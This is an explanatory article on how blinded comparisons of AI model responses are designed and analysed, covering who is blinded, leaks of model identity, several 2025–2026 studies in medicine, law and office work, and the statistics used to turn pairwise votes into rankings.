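# Blinded comparisons of AI model responses: how they work and where they fail

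## What it means to compare AI responses blind

In a blinded comparison of AI models, raters judge the models' responses without knowing which model wrote which. Researchers and companies use it for open-ended work, such as medical advice, business reports or fiction, where nobody can specify a single right answer beforehand. The method comes from medicine. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting clinical trials, traces it to Benjamin Franklin, who blindfolded people so that they could not tell when he was applying mesmerism, a popular 18th-century healing technique that turned out to be a sham.

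In a June 2026 survey, physicians compared pairs of AI answers to clinical questions, such as which laboratory tests a patient should have every year after bariatric surgery. The answers were labelled A and B, formatted identically, and shown without the names of the systems that wrote them. Physicians marked which answer was more accurate on a five-step scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", then did the same for clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of verification and completeness. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,156 such comparisons from 149 physicians on 620 questions. The answers came from OpenEvidence, a specialised clinical tool, and three general-purpose models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

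Two answers about bariatric surgery can both be correct and still differ in which tests they put first, which exceptions they mention and how easily a busy doctor can act on them. A multiple-choice exam would be easier to mark, but it wouldn't measure these differences. The radiation oncologists in *Comparative Evaluation of a Medical Large Language Model* faced the same difficulty with open-ended questions. They were told that a question might have no single clear answer, and that they should go by widely accepted medical knowledge instead of personal opinion.

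When a test depends on judgement, knowing who wrote a response can change the result. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, showed 556 people pairs of short literary passages, one by the French writer Raymond Queneau (in English translation) and one by GPT-4, and asked which better matched a given style. People chose the AI passage 55.3% of the time with no labels, 47.8% with true labels, and 61.5% with the labels swapped. The passages were the same throughout, so the labels account for the 13.7-point gap between the true and swapped conditions. The names of AI products can have a similar effect, at least on automated judges. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), Gemini's preference for responses labelled "Claude" rose from 11% to 51% when the labels were false.

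### The basic terms

The source of a response is the model or person that produced it. The source is often a person. For example, Epoch AI describes GDPval, a test of workplace tasks in which an expert ranks two unlabelled documents, one from a model and one from a human professional. A rater is anyone or anything that judges responses, such as a cardiologist who marks Answer B as more complete. The cardiologist is making a pairwise comparison, in which the rater sees two responses to the same prompt and says which is better or calls a tie. In an absolute rating, the rater scores one response on a fixed scale, as the radiation oncologists did when they scored each answer from 1 ("very bad") to 5 ("very good").

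An automated judge is a language model prompted or trained to do the rater's job. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight language models answer the 620 physicians' questions. The same models then scored all the answers from 0 to 5, with no names attached.

Agreement between raters is how often two raters who see the same thing give the same verdict, or how close their verdicts are. A loose definition can make agreement look higher than it is. Feng and colleagues counted two physicians as agreeing if their marks were within one step of each other on the five-step scale, so "A is somewhat better" agrees with "About equal". By that standard the physicians agreed 74% to 77% of the time, but two people marking at random would agree 52% of the time, because 13 of the 25 possible pairs of marks are within one step. Weighted kappa, a statistic that allows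 for chance, puts chance agreement at 0 and perfect agreement at 1, and it penalises wide disagreements more than narrow ones. It was between 0.23 and 0.38 for four of the five qualities and 0.09 for ease of verification. Specialists in the right field often disagreed about which of the same two answers was better. One physician's verdict is therefore weak evidence, and the study relies on having over a thousand verdicts.

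### Who is kept unaware, and of what

The CONSORT guideline defines blinding as withholding information about the assigned treatments from people in a trial who might be influenced by it. In comparisons of AI responses, blinding means keeping a specified party from knowing the source of each response. A description of a study as "blinded" is incomplete unless it states who was blinded and what information was withheld from them.

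Four parties can bias a comparison of AI responses. Raters are the most obvious. Analysts can also introduce bias through the choices they make after the ratings come in. Feng and colleagues excluded 18 ratings that physicians had submitted in under ten seconds. An analyst who could see which system each cut-off favoured might have chosen five seconds or twenty instead, so they fixed the analysis in advance. The study's organiser chooses the questions and writes the instructions to the models. The model's developer can prepare the model for the test if the questions get out.

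An organiser can also hide facts other than the source. A rater who knows which systems are in the study can guess from a short list. For this reason, the evaluators in *A No-Code, Guideline-Based Custom GPT Outperforms Cardiologists in Response Quality* saw only "Answer A" and "Answer B", and nobody told them that an AI had written one of the two. A rater who knows the hypothesis, such as that the specialised tool should win, may look for reasons to confirm it. A rater who sees other raters' scores may drift towards them, in which case the scores are no longer independent.

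Here is how the physicians' survey fills the grid.

| Party | Source of each response | Which systems are in the study | Hypothesis | Other raters' scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters (149 physicians) | Hidden | Not told, but OpenEvidence sent the survey | Guessable for the same reason | Not shown |
| Analyst (an independent statistician) | Hidden behind codes | Known | Known | Known, since they are the data |
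| Organiser and developer (OpenEvidence) | Known, since it generated the surveys | Known | Known | Closed to it, by the paper's account |

The blinding was weaker than two of the cells suggest. OpenEvidence emailed the invitations, so a physician could reasonably suspect that one of the answers was its own, without knowing which. The analyst might also have been able to identify OpenEvidence from the codes, because the survey software drew it more often than its rivals, with a weight of one third. If that weight was its chance of filling the first of the two places, OpenEvidence should appear in about 62% of pairs and each rival in about 46%, so anyone who counted the codes could pick it out. Nothing suggests that this changed the result, and the analysis plan was already fixed. Still, parties described as "blinded" can differ a good deal in how much they could have worked out.

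People use "single-blind" and "double-blind" to try to summarise such a grid in one word, and both terms describe the source column. In a single-blind comparison, the raters do not know the source but the people running the study do. In a double-blind comparison, a second party does not know it either, but medicine has never agreed on which party that is. The CONSORT guideline cites a survey of 200 trials described as double-blind, whose investigators had blinded 18 different combinations of people. Lang and Stroup (2020), in *Who knew?*, count 11 groups that a trial could blind, which makes 55 possible pairs. They would drop both terms and have every trial print a table of who was blinded, to what and how, with anyone who holds two roles named in a single row, as OpenEvidence is above. By the usual loose standard, the physicians' survey is double-blind if the second party is the analyst,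 and single-blind if it is the organiser.

Lang and Stroup also warn against confusing blinding with allocation concealment, which means keeping upcoming assignments secret so that nobody can steer a particular patient towards a particular treatment. The counterpart in AI comparisons is having software randomly choose which two systems to compare on each question. This prevents people from steering the pairings, while blinding reduces bias when the responses are later judged.

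Medical terms for blinding don't perfectly fit comparisons of AI responses. In a drug trial, patients' expectations can change the outcome, which is a strong reason to blind them. A comparison of AI responses has no patient, and the text of a response stays the same whatever people later believe about it. The rater corresponds to what trialists call the outcome assessor, the person who decides whether the patient got better. According to the CONSORT guideline, blinding assessors makes little difference when the outcome is death but a lot when it is subjective, such as pain. Ratings of open-ended responses are also subjective.

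### Google DeepMind's "double-blind" pilot

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a "double-blind" evaluation that hides nothing in the source column of the grid. It addresses benchmark contamination, in which a model can score better than it deserves because it saw the test prompts during training. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, compare this to a student who has peeked at the exam questions. An outside evaluator who queries a company's model over the internet reveals the prompts to the company in plain text. The evaluator could avoid this by running a private copy of the model, but that requires the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, which companies guard closely.

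The pilot used a secure enclave, a machine whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even the cloud company operating it cannot read the contents. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The enclave issues a signed fingerprint of the software it is running, which the developer and the evaluator both check. The developer uploads the model's weights and the evaluator uploads the prompts. The enclave runs the code only after both have approved it, and it releases the results to the party they agreed on beforehand.

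AVERI, a nonprofit that researches AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in this way. It used prompts that no model had ever processed, from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts. OpenMined, the nonprofit whose software coordinated the exchange, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that Google saw neither the prompts nor the responses. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI gave Google a confidential report and nobody published a score.

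Trask and colleagues list gaps in the secrecy. AVERI accepted the arrangement even though it could not inspect all of Google's code, some of which was proprietary. Google's services also signed and verified the enclave's fingerprint, so the evaluators had to trust Google to some degree.

AVERI's staff graded the responses knowing that every one came from Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The enclave hid the model's weights but not who made it, so a grader's low opinion of Google, or hope of working with it again, could still have affected the grades. There is no sign that this happened. In medicine, blinding keeps expectations away from the people who receive, give or assess a treatment, whereas the pilot kept each organisation's secrets from the other. Its grid therefore needs two extra columns, for prompts and for weights. The pilot also included only one model, so it did not compare models at all.

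The physicians' survey has the opposite gap. Its raters did not know the source of each response, but Feng and colleagues sent the questions to all four systems through the developers' own interfaces and later published the questions, so future models can train on them. An evaluator could close both gaps by running two models in enclaves and shuffling the unlabelled responses before any grader reads them. The pilot shows that running one small model in an enclave is feasible. Trask and colleagues say that most of the cost lies in legal agreements and code review, and that encryption adds less than 5% to the computing.

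### Recognition, belief and taste

Even after an organiser removes every name, using the steps in the next section, raters may still know, or think they know, which model wrote each response.

Identifiability is how accurately someone can infer the source of a response from the response itself. It can be high even in a study that followed every blinding procedure. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, which compared physicians with ChatGPT on questions about drug treatment, all three evaluators were formally blinded, yet all three reliably identified the chatbot's answers. The paper calls this "de facto unblinding". Feng and colleagues worried that citations could also reveal the source, since systems differ in what they cite and how. They showed citations to only a third of their physicians and excluded those ratings from the main analysis.

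Identity bias is a change in a rating caused by what the rater knows or believes about the source. Recognizing the source doesn't always cause it, since a rater can be sure that ChatGPT wrote Answer A and still judge it fairly. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated advice labelled "AI" as less reliable and less empathic than advice labelled "human", though no harder to understand. The belief doesn't have to be true to affect the rating. The clinicians in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* guessed authorship at about the level of chance, but they gave better ratings to whatever they believed an expert had written. Their ratings may also have influenced their guesses, since a clinician who likes an answer may conclude that an expert wrote it.

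Raters' bias tilts a comparison toward the source they favor only if they can identify that source better than chance. Suppose raters compare a human answer with an AI answer and add half a point to the one they think is human. If they guess right 90% of the time, human answers gain 0.45 points on average and AI answers 0.05, a tilt of 0.4 points. If they guess right half the time, each side gains 0.25 and the tilt disappears, although the ratings become noisier. In general, the tilt is (2a − 1) × b, where a is the accuracy of the guesses and b is the size of the bonus.

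Hiding names cannot remove style preference, a liking for a certain length, layout or tone, because a judge can have that preference without guessing who wrote an answer. Ansari and colleagues found a similar effect in automated judges. With names hidden, the judges ranked their own answers an average of 1.22 positions higher than the other judges ranked the same answers. Revealing the names shrank that gap by about 0.09 positions. The judges were therefore responding mostly to the text, but they could as easily have favored answers that matched their own idea of good medicine as answers written in a style they liked.

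## How the source of a response is hidden, step by step

Deleting the model's name is the easiest part of hiding the source of a response. File names, fonts and screen positions can still reveal the source, and knowing it can influence the analyst's choices. Organisers therefore collect the responses, clean them, display them alike, randomise the pairs and positions, lock away the key that matches codes to models, gather the ratings, analyse them using only the codes, and then reveal the names.

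### From collecting the responses to revealing the names

The organiser should fix and publish the settings under which every system answers. In the physicians' survey, all four systems answered through their programming interfaces. The three general-purpose models had web search switched on and a temperature of zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's word choice. OpenEvidence has no version numbers, so Feng and colleagues gave the date of the version they used, 15 June 2026. They avoided copying its answers from the website because copying can cut text short or leave odd formatting, and a rater might learn to associate such flaws with one system. Publishing the settings also makes it harder for an organiser to rerun a favoured model until it produces a good answer.

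Sometimes the systems can't all answer through the same interface. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had models produce spreadsheets, slide decks and other office files. They ran Claude through its ordinary user interface to get its file-creation feature, and gave OpenAI's models web search and a tool for running code. Each model had suitable tools, but some differences between the files may come from the tools rather than the models.

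Next the organiser removes names, the most direct clue to the source, from the text, file names and metadata (hidden fields that record details such as a document's author). Searching for the product's name is not enough, because the text may also contain the developer's name or a description of the model.

The survey's software showed both answers in the same format, which removed differences in fonts, spacing and other visual habits but left the writing unchanged. In the pair on bariatric surgery that Feng and colleagues print as a sample, one answer gives explanations in full sentences, with bullet points such as "Why it matters". The other lists tests in short phrases, each followed by a dash and a reason. A physician who knew either system well might still have recognised its answer.

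Software then draws two systems for each question and decides at random which answer goes on the left. If one system always appeared on the left, a rater who recognised it once would know it every time. Random placement also spreads the effect of position bias (a tendency to favour a response because of where it is shown) evenly across the systems.

Someone who neither rates the responses nor analyses the ratings should hold the key, the list that matches codes to systems. Changing the codes from one response to the next also helps. If a system is "Model 3" throughout, raters can form an opinion of Model 3 and carry it into later ratings without learning the system's name. Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* by giving transcripts random codes.

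Raters should then work alone, so that one person's guess about the source doesn't spread to the others. They can still train together beforehand. Schmidgall and colleagues had their graders score five practice transcripts separately and then compare the scores in a 90-minute video call. The practice transcripts did not count towards the results.

The analyst receives the ratings under codes and decides how to calculate the main result before learning which model each code stands for. This keeps the models' names from influencing choices such as how to add up the scores. Schmidgall and colleagues added up 22 scores per transcript and counted any item marked "not applicable" as zero. By that rule, their newly trained model beat the older one in 46 of 60 pairs. If they had averaged only the applicable items, it would have won 45. The choice made little difference here, but it could decide a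 closer comparison.

Unblinding comes last, when the main analysis is complete. New analyses after that are often useful, but readers should know that whoever designed them had already seen which model was ahead.

### The physicians' survey

Feng and colleagues started from 3,600 questions that physicians had typed into OpenEvidence between 7 and 14 June 2026, 100 from each of 36 specialities. They left out follow-up questions, questions in other languages and anything that might identify a patient, and had a language model reword the rest slightly. Each of the 149 physicians received up to 18 questions from their own speciality. They rated about eight pairs on average and typically spent around two minutes on each.

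The main result for each of the five qualities is a win difference, the share of comparisons a system won minus the share it lost. Against GPT-5.5, for example, OpenEvidence had the more accurate answer in 45.0% of comparisons and the less accurate one in 14.7%, a win difference of 30.3 points, and the remaining 40% were ties. A system's overall figure gives equal weight to each of its three rivals, so it doesn't matter that OpenEvidence appeared more often than the others.

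The analyst didn't need to know any names to test whether chance could explain the results, because the test works on coded labels. The analyst flipped the winner of each comparison at random, left the ties alone, and counted how often a difference as large as the real one appeared. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7 points and GPT-5.5 scored −21.1, and for each of them a difference that large appeared less than once in a thousand tries. Claude Opus 4.8 (−1.5) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (−2.1) were too close to zero to rule out chance.

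OpenEvidence led by 24.7 points on accuracy, but it won fewer than half of its comparisons with each rival because physicians so often called a tie. When Feng and colleagues counted only verdicts of "much better" as wins, the lead fell to 9.6 points, which means many of the preferences behind it were mild. OpenEvidence's lead was narrowest on accuracy and widest on source quality, at 38.8 points.

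The study had several checks for bias that might get past the blinding. The table gives the win difference for accuracy in each.

| Comparisons counted | OpenEvidence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only (main analysis) | +24.7 | −21.1 | −1.5 | −2.1 |
| Text with citations | +35.7 | −15.3 | −11.2 | −9.3 |
| Physicians with an OpenEvidence account | +33.8 | −21.4 | −5.8 | −4.4 |
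| Physicians without an account | +22.6 | −16.2 | −3.6 | −4.6 |
| System's answer was the longer one | +35.9 | +2.1 | +7.1 | +6.1 |
| System's answer was the shorter one | +17.2 | −23.2 | −20.9 | −25.5 |
| HealthBench questions | +14.1 | −8.0 | −9.1 | −2.9 |

OpenEvidence's lead was 11 points larger among the 49 physicians who saw citations, which can reveal a vendor, than among those who didn't. Physicians could have recognized the vendor, but they could also have trusted the answers more because respected guidelines backed the claims. The lead in verifiability rose even more, from 26.2 to 59.7 points, and good references do make an answer easier to verify. Physicians were assigned to the two groups at random, so differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the larger lead. The design can't separate the effect of recognizing the vendor from the effect of the citations themselves.

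Hiding the citations also made it harder for physicians in the main analysis to judge the quality of an answer's sources. They could go only by what the answer mentioned in its text, such as the name of a guideline. OpenEvidence's widest lead, on source quality, is therefore based on little evidence, although it was even wider when the citations were visible.

About half of the physicians had an OpenEvidence account, and they favoured it by 11 points more than the others did. Both groups include physicians who saw citations, so their combined average is higher than the main result. People who use a tool every day may recognise its answers or have come to expect answers written that way. Physicians who already liked this kind of answer may also have been more likely to sign up. Those without an account still put OpenEvidence 22.6 points ahead, so account holders alone don't explain its lead.

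Longer answers did better whichever system wrote them. GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons. When it wrote the longer one, it led by 2.1 points, but there were so few of these cases that the figure could be off by about 16 points either way. OpenEvidence led by 17.2 points even when its answer was shorter, so length can't explain its whole lead, though it may well explain much of why GPT-5.5 came last. Blinding can't show whether physicians favored length itself or the information in the extra words.

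### What blinding could not fix in the survey

OpenEvidence helped plan the data collection, ran it, and paid the physicians. None of the paper's authors work for the company, and they have published the questions, answers and ratings for others to check. Readers still have to trust that OpenEvidence, a competitor, followed the agreed plan.

Hiding the source of an answer does not remove the advantage a system gets from questions that suit it. Feng and colleagues took their questions from OpenEvidence's own platform, and physicians may send it the kinds of question it handles well. They therefore repeated the test on 187 questions from HealthBench, a public set of health questions from OpenAI. OpenEvidence still led on accuracy, but by 14.1 points instead of 24.7. They also discuss a study by Vishwanath and colleagues, published the same month, which used questions from an organisation's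 in-house ChatGPT. In that study, general-purpose models beat specialised tools, including OpenEvidence, on several clinical qualities. In each study, the side whose users supplied the questions came out ahead. The studies also differ in other ways, including the number of raters (12 against 149) and the rating method, so the choice of questions may not be the main reason.

OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, of whom 214 responded and 149 (1.2%) completed the study. Account holders were more likely to complete it (1.6%) than non-holders (1.0%). Blinding makes the comparison fairer among those who take part, but it can't show whether the other 98.8% would have agreed. They may well differ, for example in how much they enjoy reading AI answers.

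### Files that carry a style of their own

Blinding is harder in GDPval, which OpenAI built from the real work of professionals in 44 occupations, because the responses are often whole documents. For 220 of the tasks, human raters from the relevant occupation compare unlabelled work after seeing the request and any reference files. The headline figure is how often a model's work beats a human professional's. Each comparison took over an hour on average, compared with about two minutes in the physicians' survey.

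For each task, Patwardhan and colleagues collected three attempts from every model and had three different people grade each attempt. This kept one lucky or broken file, or one grader's eccentric opinion, from deciding the result. Using several graders was worthwhile because human graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time. With nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks, each model required 1,980 comparisons, or roughly 2,000 hours of professional time.

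The team removed model names from the file names, but raters may still have recognised some models' work, according to a footnote in the paper. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally called itself Grok. The team left style and content unchanged "to preserve sample identity", so that raters would judge what the models actually produced.

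There's a good argument for leaving style unedited, since it was part of what the raters were judging. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. Before the team improved its instructions, more than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. Editing all the files into one house style would have erased Claude's advantage and fixed GPT-5's mistakes. Rewriting first-person sentences or replacing em dashes would be less drastic, but raters would still be partly grading the editor's work.

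The argument is weaker for Grok's name. Replacing it with "the assistant" would have changed almost nothing that a client cares about, and it would have removed the only clue that identifies the model without guesswork. Before collection starts, an organiser can decide to replace explicit names, log every replacement, and leave everything else as it is.

GDPval mainly compared a model's work with a human's, so a rater could be biased just by noticing that one file looked AI-written. Em dashes might reveal this even to someone who couldn't tell GPT-5 from Claude. The footnote shows that raters could have recognized AI work, but not that they did or that it changed any scores.

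Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the 2025 results, with 47.6% of its work rated as good as or better than the professional's. That figure is now out of date, because the 2025 comparison doesn't include newer models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which the physicians' survey was using by June 2026.

### Hiding the hypothesis and the pairing

Schmidgall and colleagues, mostly at Google, hid more from their raters than either of these studies did. They tested whether training on simulated patients had made a small Gemini model better at psychiatric intake, the first interview, in which a clinician takes a history and works towards a diagnosis. Thirty-two psychiatrists played patients in 60 scenarios. Each scenario ran twice, once with the trained model and once with the original, at least 48 hours apart and in a varied order. Fifteen other psychiatrists then graded the 120 transcripts.

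The graders knew only that the study compared "two conversational clinical AI systems for psychiatric encounters". The team didn't tell them that one was a trained version of the other, which one it hoped would win, or that the transcripts came in pairs. No grader scored both transcripts from the same scenario. The team put headings, punctuation and line breaks into a common template and removed the counts of turns. It also excluded graders who had published on AI in psychiatry within the past two years, since they might have expectations.

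Hiding the pairing prevents a grader from comparing two interviews with the same patient and working out which model is the improved one. But the two transcripts in a pair always had different graders, so the weaker interview could come out ahead if its grader was more lenient. Because only one person scored each transcript, the study can't measure how often graders would have disagreed.

Interview length remained a clue to which model had produced a transcript. The trained model's interviews had a median of 60 turns, while the original's had a median of 8 and a maximum of 17. Each grader scored about eight transcripts, and anyone who read a few of each kind could have sorted them into two groups. Sorting alone would not have identified the models, because the graders had no information about which group was supposed to be better. They might still have assumed that the thorough-looking interviews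 came from the improved system.

Schmidgall and colleagues tested whether length affected the result by checking whether the trained model gained more in scenarios where its interview was longer by a wider margin. The correlation was weak, at 0.18, and not clearly different from zero. That is mildly reassuring, but if graders gave every obviously long interview the same bonus, the correlation would be close to zero even though length had affected the result. A better test would compare interviews of similar length, but the two models seldom produced them.

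The psychiatrists who played the patients also rated the models, but their blinding was weaker. They didn't know which model was which, but each took part in both interviews for a scenario and almost certainly noticed that one took several times as long. The paper calls the study double-blind, which here refers to the two groups of raters, the role-players and the graders.

### Raters who had collected the responses themselves

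In all of these studies, raters first saw each response after its label had been removed. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026), participants collected the responses themselves and could see which product had written each one. Each of the 47 participants pasted the same 62 questions into the websites of ten AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and collected 620 responses. For what the paper calls a blinded evaluation, the researchers then removed the identifying metadata, shuffled the responses and had the participants rate them in a spreadsheet, beside a reference answer by experts.

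How well the source is hidden depends a lot on whether participants rated the responses they had collected themselves. This isn't clear from the description of the procedure, and neither is who removed the metadata. But participants can't all have rated one shared set of 620 responses. If they had, each refusal would have been counted 47 times, and the products refused to answer in 82 of the 29,140 evaluations, which is not a multiple of 47. The simplest explanation is that people rated what they had collected, though they may have swapped.

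Participants scored refusals unblinded, with the product's name on the screen. They were instructed to record each refusal when it happened and give it the lowest score. This affects only 0.3% of the data, and because the score was fixed, participants could not use it to favour a product.

For the rest, the label was hidden during rating, but the rater had already seen it. Few people could remember 620 separate answers over several weeks, but these participants were well prepared to recognise the ten products by how they write. They had just read 62 labelled examples from each, and most of them used such products every day for work. They also knew exactly which ten were in the study, whereas the physicians in Feng and colleagues' survey received no such list.

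If participants rated their own collections, the study wasn't blind, because they had known the source of every response, even though the spreadsheet didn't show it. If they swapped collections, the study was blind, but the raters were unusually well prepared to guess the sources. The description "unlabelled at the time of rating" would be accurate in either case.

Aledhari and colleagues converted the ratings into a deviation from the reference answer, where 0% is a perfect match and 100% the worst possible score. Claude and Gemini scored 47.0% and 49.4%, while the other eight products scored between 77.6% and 80.5%. Software that compared the same responses with the reference answers for meaning, wording and length found hardly any difference between the products. The gap between Claude and ChatGPT was 33.5 points in the human ratings and 1.2 points in the software's. Aledhari and colleagues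 conclude that people notice a kind of quality that such software misses. People may instead have recognised the products and rated their reputations.

Some of the data suggest that reputation isn't the whole explanation. The gap between the top two products and the rest ranged from 0 to 73 points depending on the question, and on specialist professional knowledge Gemini did no better than the other eight. If the raters had simply liked Gemini, it should have scored higher there too. The close agreement among raters isn't evidence either way, because people who share an opinion of a brand will also agree.

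Using different people for the two jobs could have avoided the problem. A few assistants or a script could have collected the responses, and the 47 participants could have started with the unlabelled spreadsheet.

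## Choosing between two responses or scoring one at a time

After hiding the model names, the organiser has to choose between pairwise comparisons and absolute ratings. The choice can change which model ranks higher, and it affects how much the remaining clues to the models' identities matter.

### What each format measures

A pairwise comparison shows whether a response was judged better than its rival, not whether it was good. A model that wins 80% of its comparisons may be excellent, or it may have faced weak opponents. If two answers both recommend a dangerous dose, a physician can still mark one as better. An absolute rating can reveal the problem because both answers should get a low score.

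An absolute rating depends on how the rater uses the scale. Suppose a strict rater gives most decent answers a 3 out of 5 and a lenient rater gives them a 4. If the strict rater scores only model A and the lenient rater scores only model B, B scores a point higher even when the models are equally good. The difference cancels out if both raters score both models. It never arises in a pairwise comparison, because the same person judges both responses at once.

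Either format can ask about several qualities separately. Feng and colleagues asked for five verdicts on each pair. In *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (2026), 16 physicians who didn't know who had written the responses gave each one a score from 0 to 3 for accuracy and another for completeness. Separate ratings show where a model's lead comes from, but they aren't fully independent, because a rater who likes an answer overall tends to mark it up on everything. Psychologists call this a halo effect. On a four-point scale, two answers can also both earn a 3 even if one is clearly better.

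### Ties and forced choices

Suppose model A wins 45 of 100 comparisons with model B, loses 25 and ties 30. Its win difference is 45 − 25, or +20 points. Its win rate is 45% if ties count as zero wins, 60% if each tie counts as half a win, and 64% if the analyst excludes ties and divides 45 by 70. A reader can't interpret a win rate without knowing which method the analyst chose. The win difference avoids that choice, but it doesn't show the number of ties, since 20 wins and 80 ties would also give +20.

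A tie may mean that both responses are good, that both are bad, or that the rater can't tell. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied votes from Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. Between 30% and 40% of the votes were ties. Ties were 37% more likely on questions that GPT-4.1 rated very easy, but they hardly depended on how close the two models' overall ratings were. A strong model and a weak one can both answer an easy question correctly, such as what the capital of France is.

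Some studies don't allow ties. *MedCaseAgent* (2026) had 32 clinicians compare AI-written case reports with published ones and pick the one they preferred in each pair. *CARE* (2026) uses an automated judge whose prompt offers six grades of preference, with instructions to choose "slightly better" when the responses are very close. A forced choice gives every comparison a winner, but undecided raters have to choose on some basis, such as length. If the 30 ties in the example above split evenly, A wins 60 to 40. If undecided raters always choose the longer answer, A wins 75 to 25 when its answers are always longer and loses 45 to 55 when B's are.

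A scale that runs from "much better" to "slightly better" records how strong each preference is. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) judged some pairs twice. They preferred the same response again in 34 of the 46 cases where they had first said "much better", and in 17 of the 29 where they had said "slightly better". Strong preferences may well be more stable, but with so few cases the difference could be chance. These scales also bring back the problem of strict and lenient raters, because one person may say "much better" where another would say "slightly better".

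### From votes to one score per model

Comparing every pair of responses gets expensive. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested automated judges on 650 questions with six answers each, which makes 15 pairs per question. It estimates that repeating the checks with human experts would take 100 days and cost about $82,000. Most studies therefore collect only some of the possible comparisons and use a statistical model to estimate the rest.

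The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a single number for its strength. The chance that A beats B depends only on the gap between their strengths, a and b:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

If model A wins 60 of 100 comparisons with model B and none are ties, its odds of winning are 60 to 40, or 1.5. The difference between the two models' strength scores is the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.405. Adding the same amount to every model's score doesn't change the predicted odds, so a score is meaningful only relative to the other scores.

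Elo, the rating system from chess, uses the same curve in different units, with 400 points for odds of 10 to 1. A gap of 0.405 is about 70 Elo points. The original Elo system also updates the ratings after every game, by the difference between the actual and expected result times a fixed step size. With a step size of 32, a player who had a 60% chance of winning gains 12.8 points for a win and loses 19.2 for a loss. Updating after every game suits chess players, whose ability changes over time. In *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024) recommend caution in using it for models that stay the same, because scores updated vote by vote never settle on the true strengths, whereas a fit to all the votes at once does, if true strengths exist. Arena uses Bradley-Terry, partly because it is easy to add terms for style.

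Representing each model with a single number requires a strong assumption. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, then A has to beat C 69% of the time, because the two odds of 1.5 multiply to 2.25. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, checked such predictions against 1.8 million Arena votes. Votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as predicted. If that figure multiplies the gap in strength, a predicted win rate of 60% would actually be about 64%. They attribute this to voters deciding on the few details that differ between near-copies. A developer who compares a new version with the old one by their scores could therefore underestimate how strongly people prefer the winner.

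Bradley-Terry also can't represent a cycle, in which A usually beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), cycles occur when different qualities decide different comparisons. Suppose the usual winner of each pair wins 60% of the time. If every pair is compared equally often, Bradley-Terry rates the three models as equal. If A and B are compared three times as often as each of the other pairs, it rates A about 40 Elo points above B, with C in between, even though nobody's preferences have changed. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) discusses one alternative, averaging each model's win rates against the others. All three models then score 50% in both cases, but a model's average can change when another model is added or removed.

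The Bradley-Terry formula does not allow for ties, so analysts often count each one as half a win for each side. In 1970, the statistician Davidson added a parameter, ν, for how readily raters call a tie. If A and B have strengths p = exp(a) and q = exp(b), the chances of a win for A, a win for B and a tie are in the proportions p : q : ν√(pq). As *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) explains, Davidson wanted the ratio of wins to losses to depend only on the strengths, and the chance of a tie to be proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning.

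In the example with 45 wins, 25 losses and 30 ties, the ratio of wins to losses is 1.8, so Davidson's gap is 0.588, or 102 Elo points. The value of ν is 30/√(45 × 25), about 0.89. Counting ties as half a win makes the score 60 to 40 and the gap only 70 Elo points for the same votes.

With that value of ν, equal models should tie 31% of the time, and models 200 Elo points apart should tie 28% of the time. Under Davidson's version, a tie is therefore weak evidence that two models are close, which fits what Tang and colleagues found. But the version uses the same ν for easy and hard questions. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) points out that it also still ranks models in a single order when their results form a cycle.

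### The case for pairs: lawyers and legal work

To test which format is more accurate, researchers need responses whose true order of quality they know. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) created such responses for *JudgmentBench*. They took 30 tasks from Harvey, a legal AI company, such as revising an indemnification clause in the client's favour. Claude Opus 4.6 did each task under instructions to produce "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" work. The instructions varied six qualities together, including precision, completeness and willingness to take a position.

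Fifty-one lawyers with a median of ten years' experience judged the outputs. On each task, a lawyer either compared every pair of the three outputs or scored each output separately with a rubric, a list of specific points that experts had written for that task. The lawyers alternated between the two methods and produced 1,530 preferences and 1,539 rubric scores.

The lawyers preferred the output that was meant to be better in 66.9% of comparisons. The rubric scores ranked that output higher only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half, while chance would give 50%. Comparisons were also faster, taking a median of 1.92 minutes against 4.73 for a rubric score.

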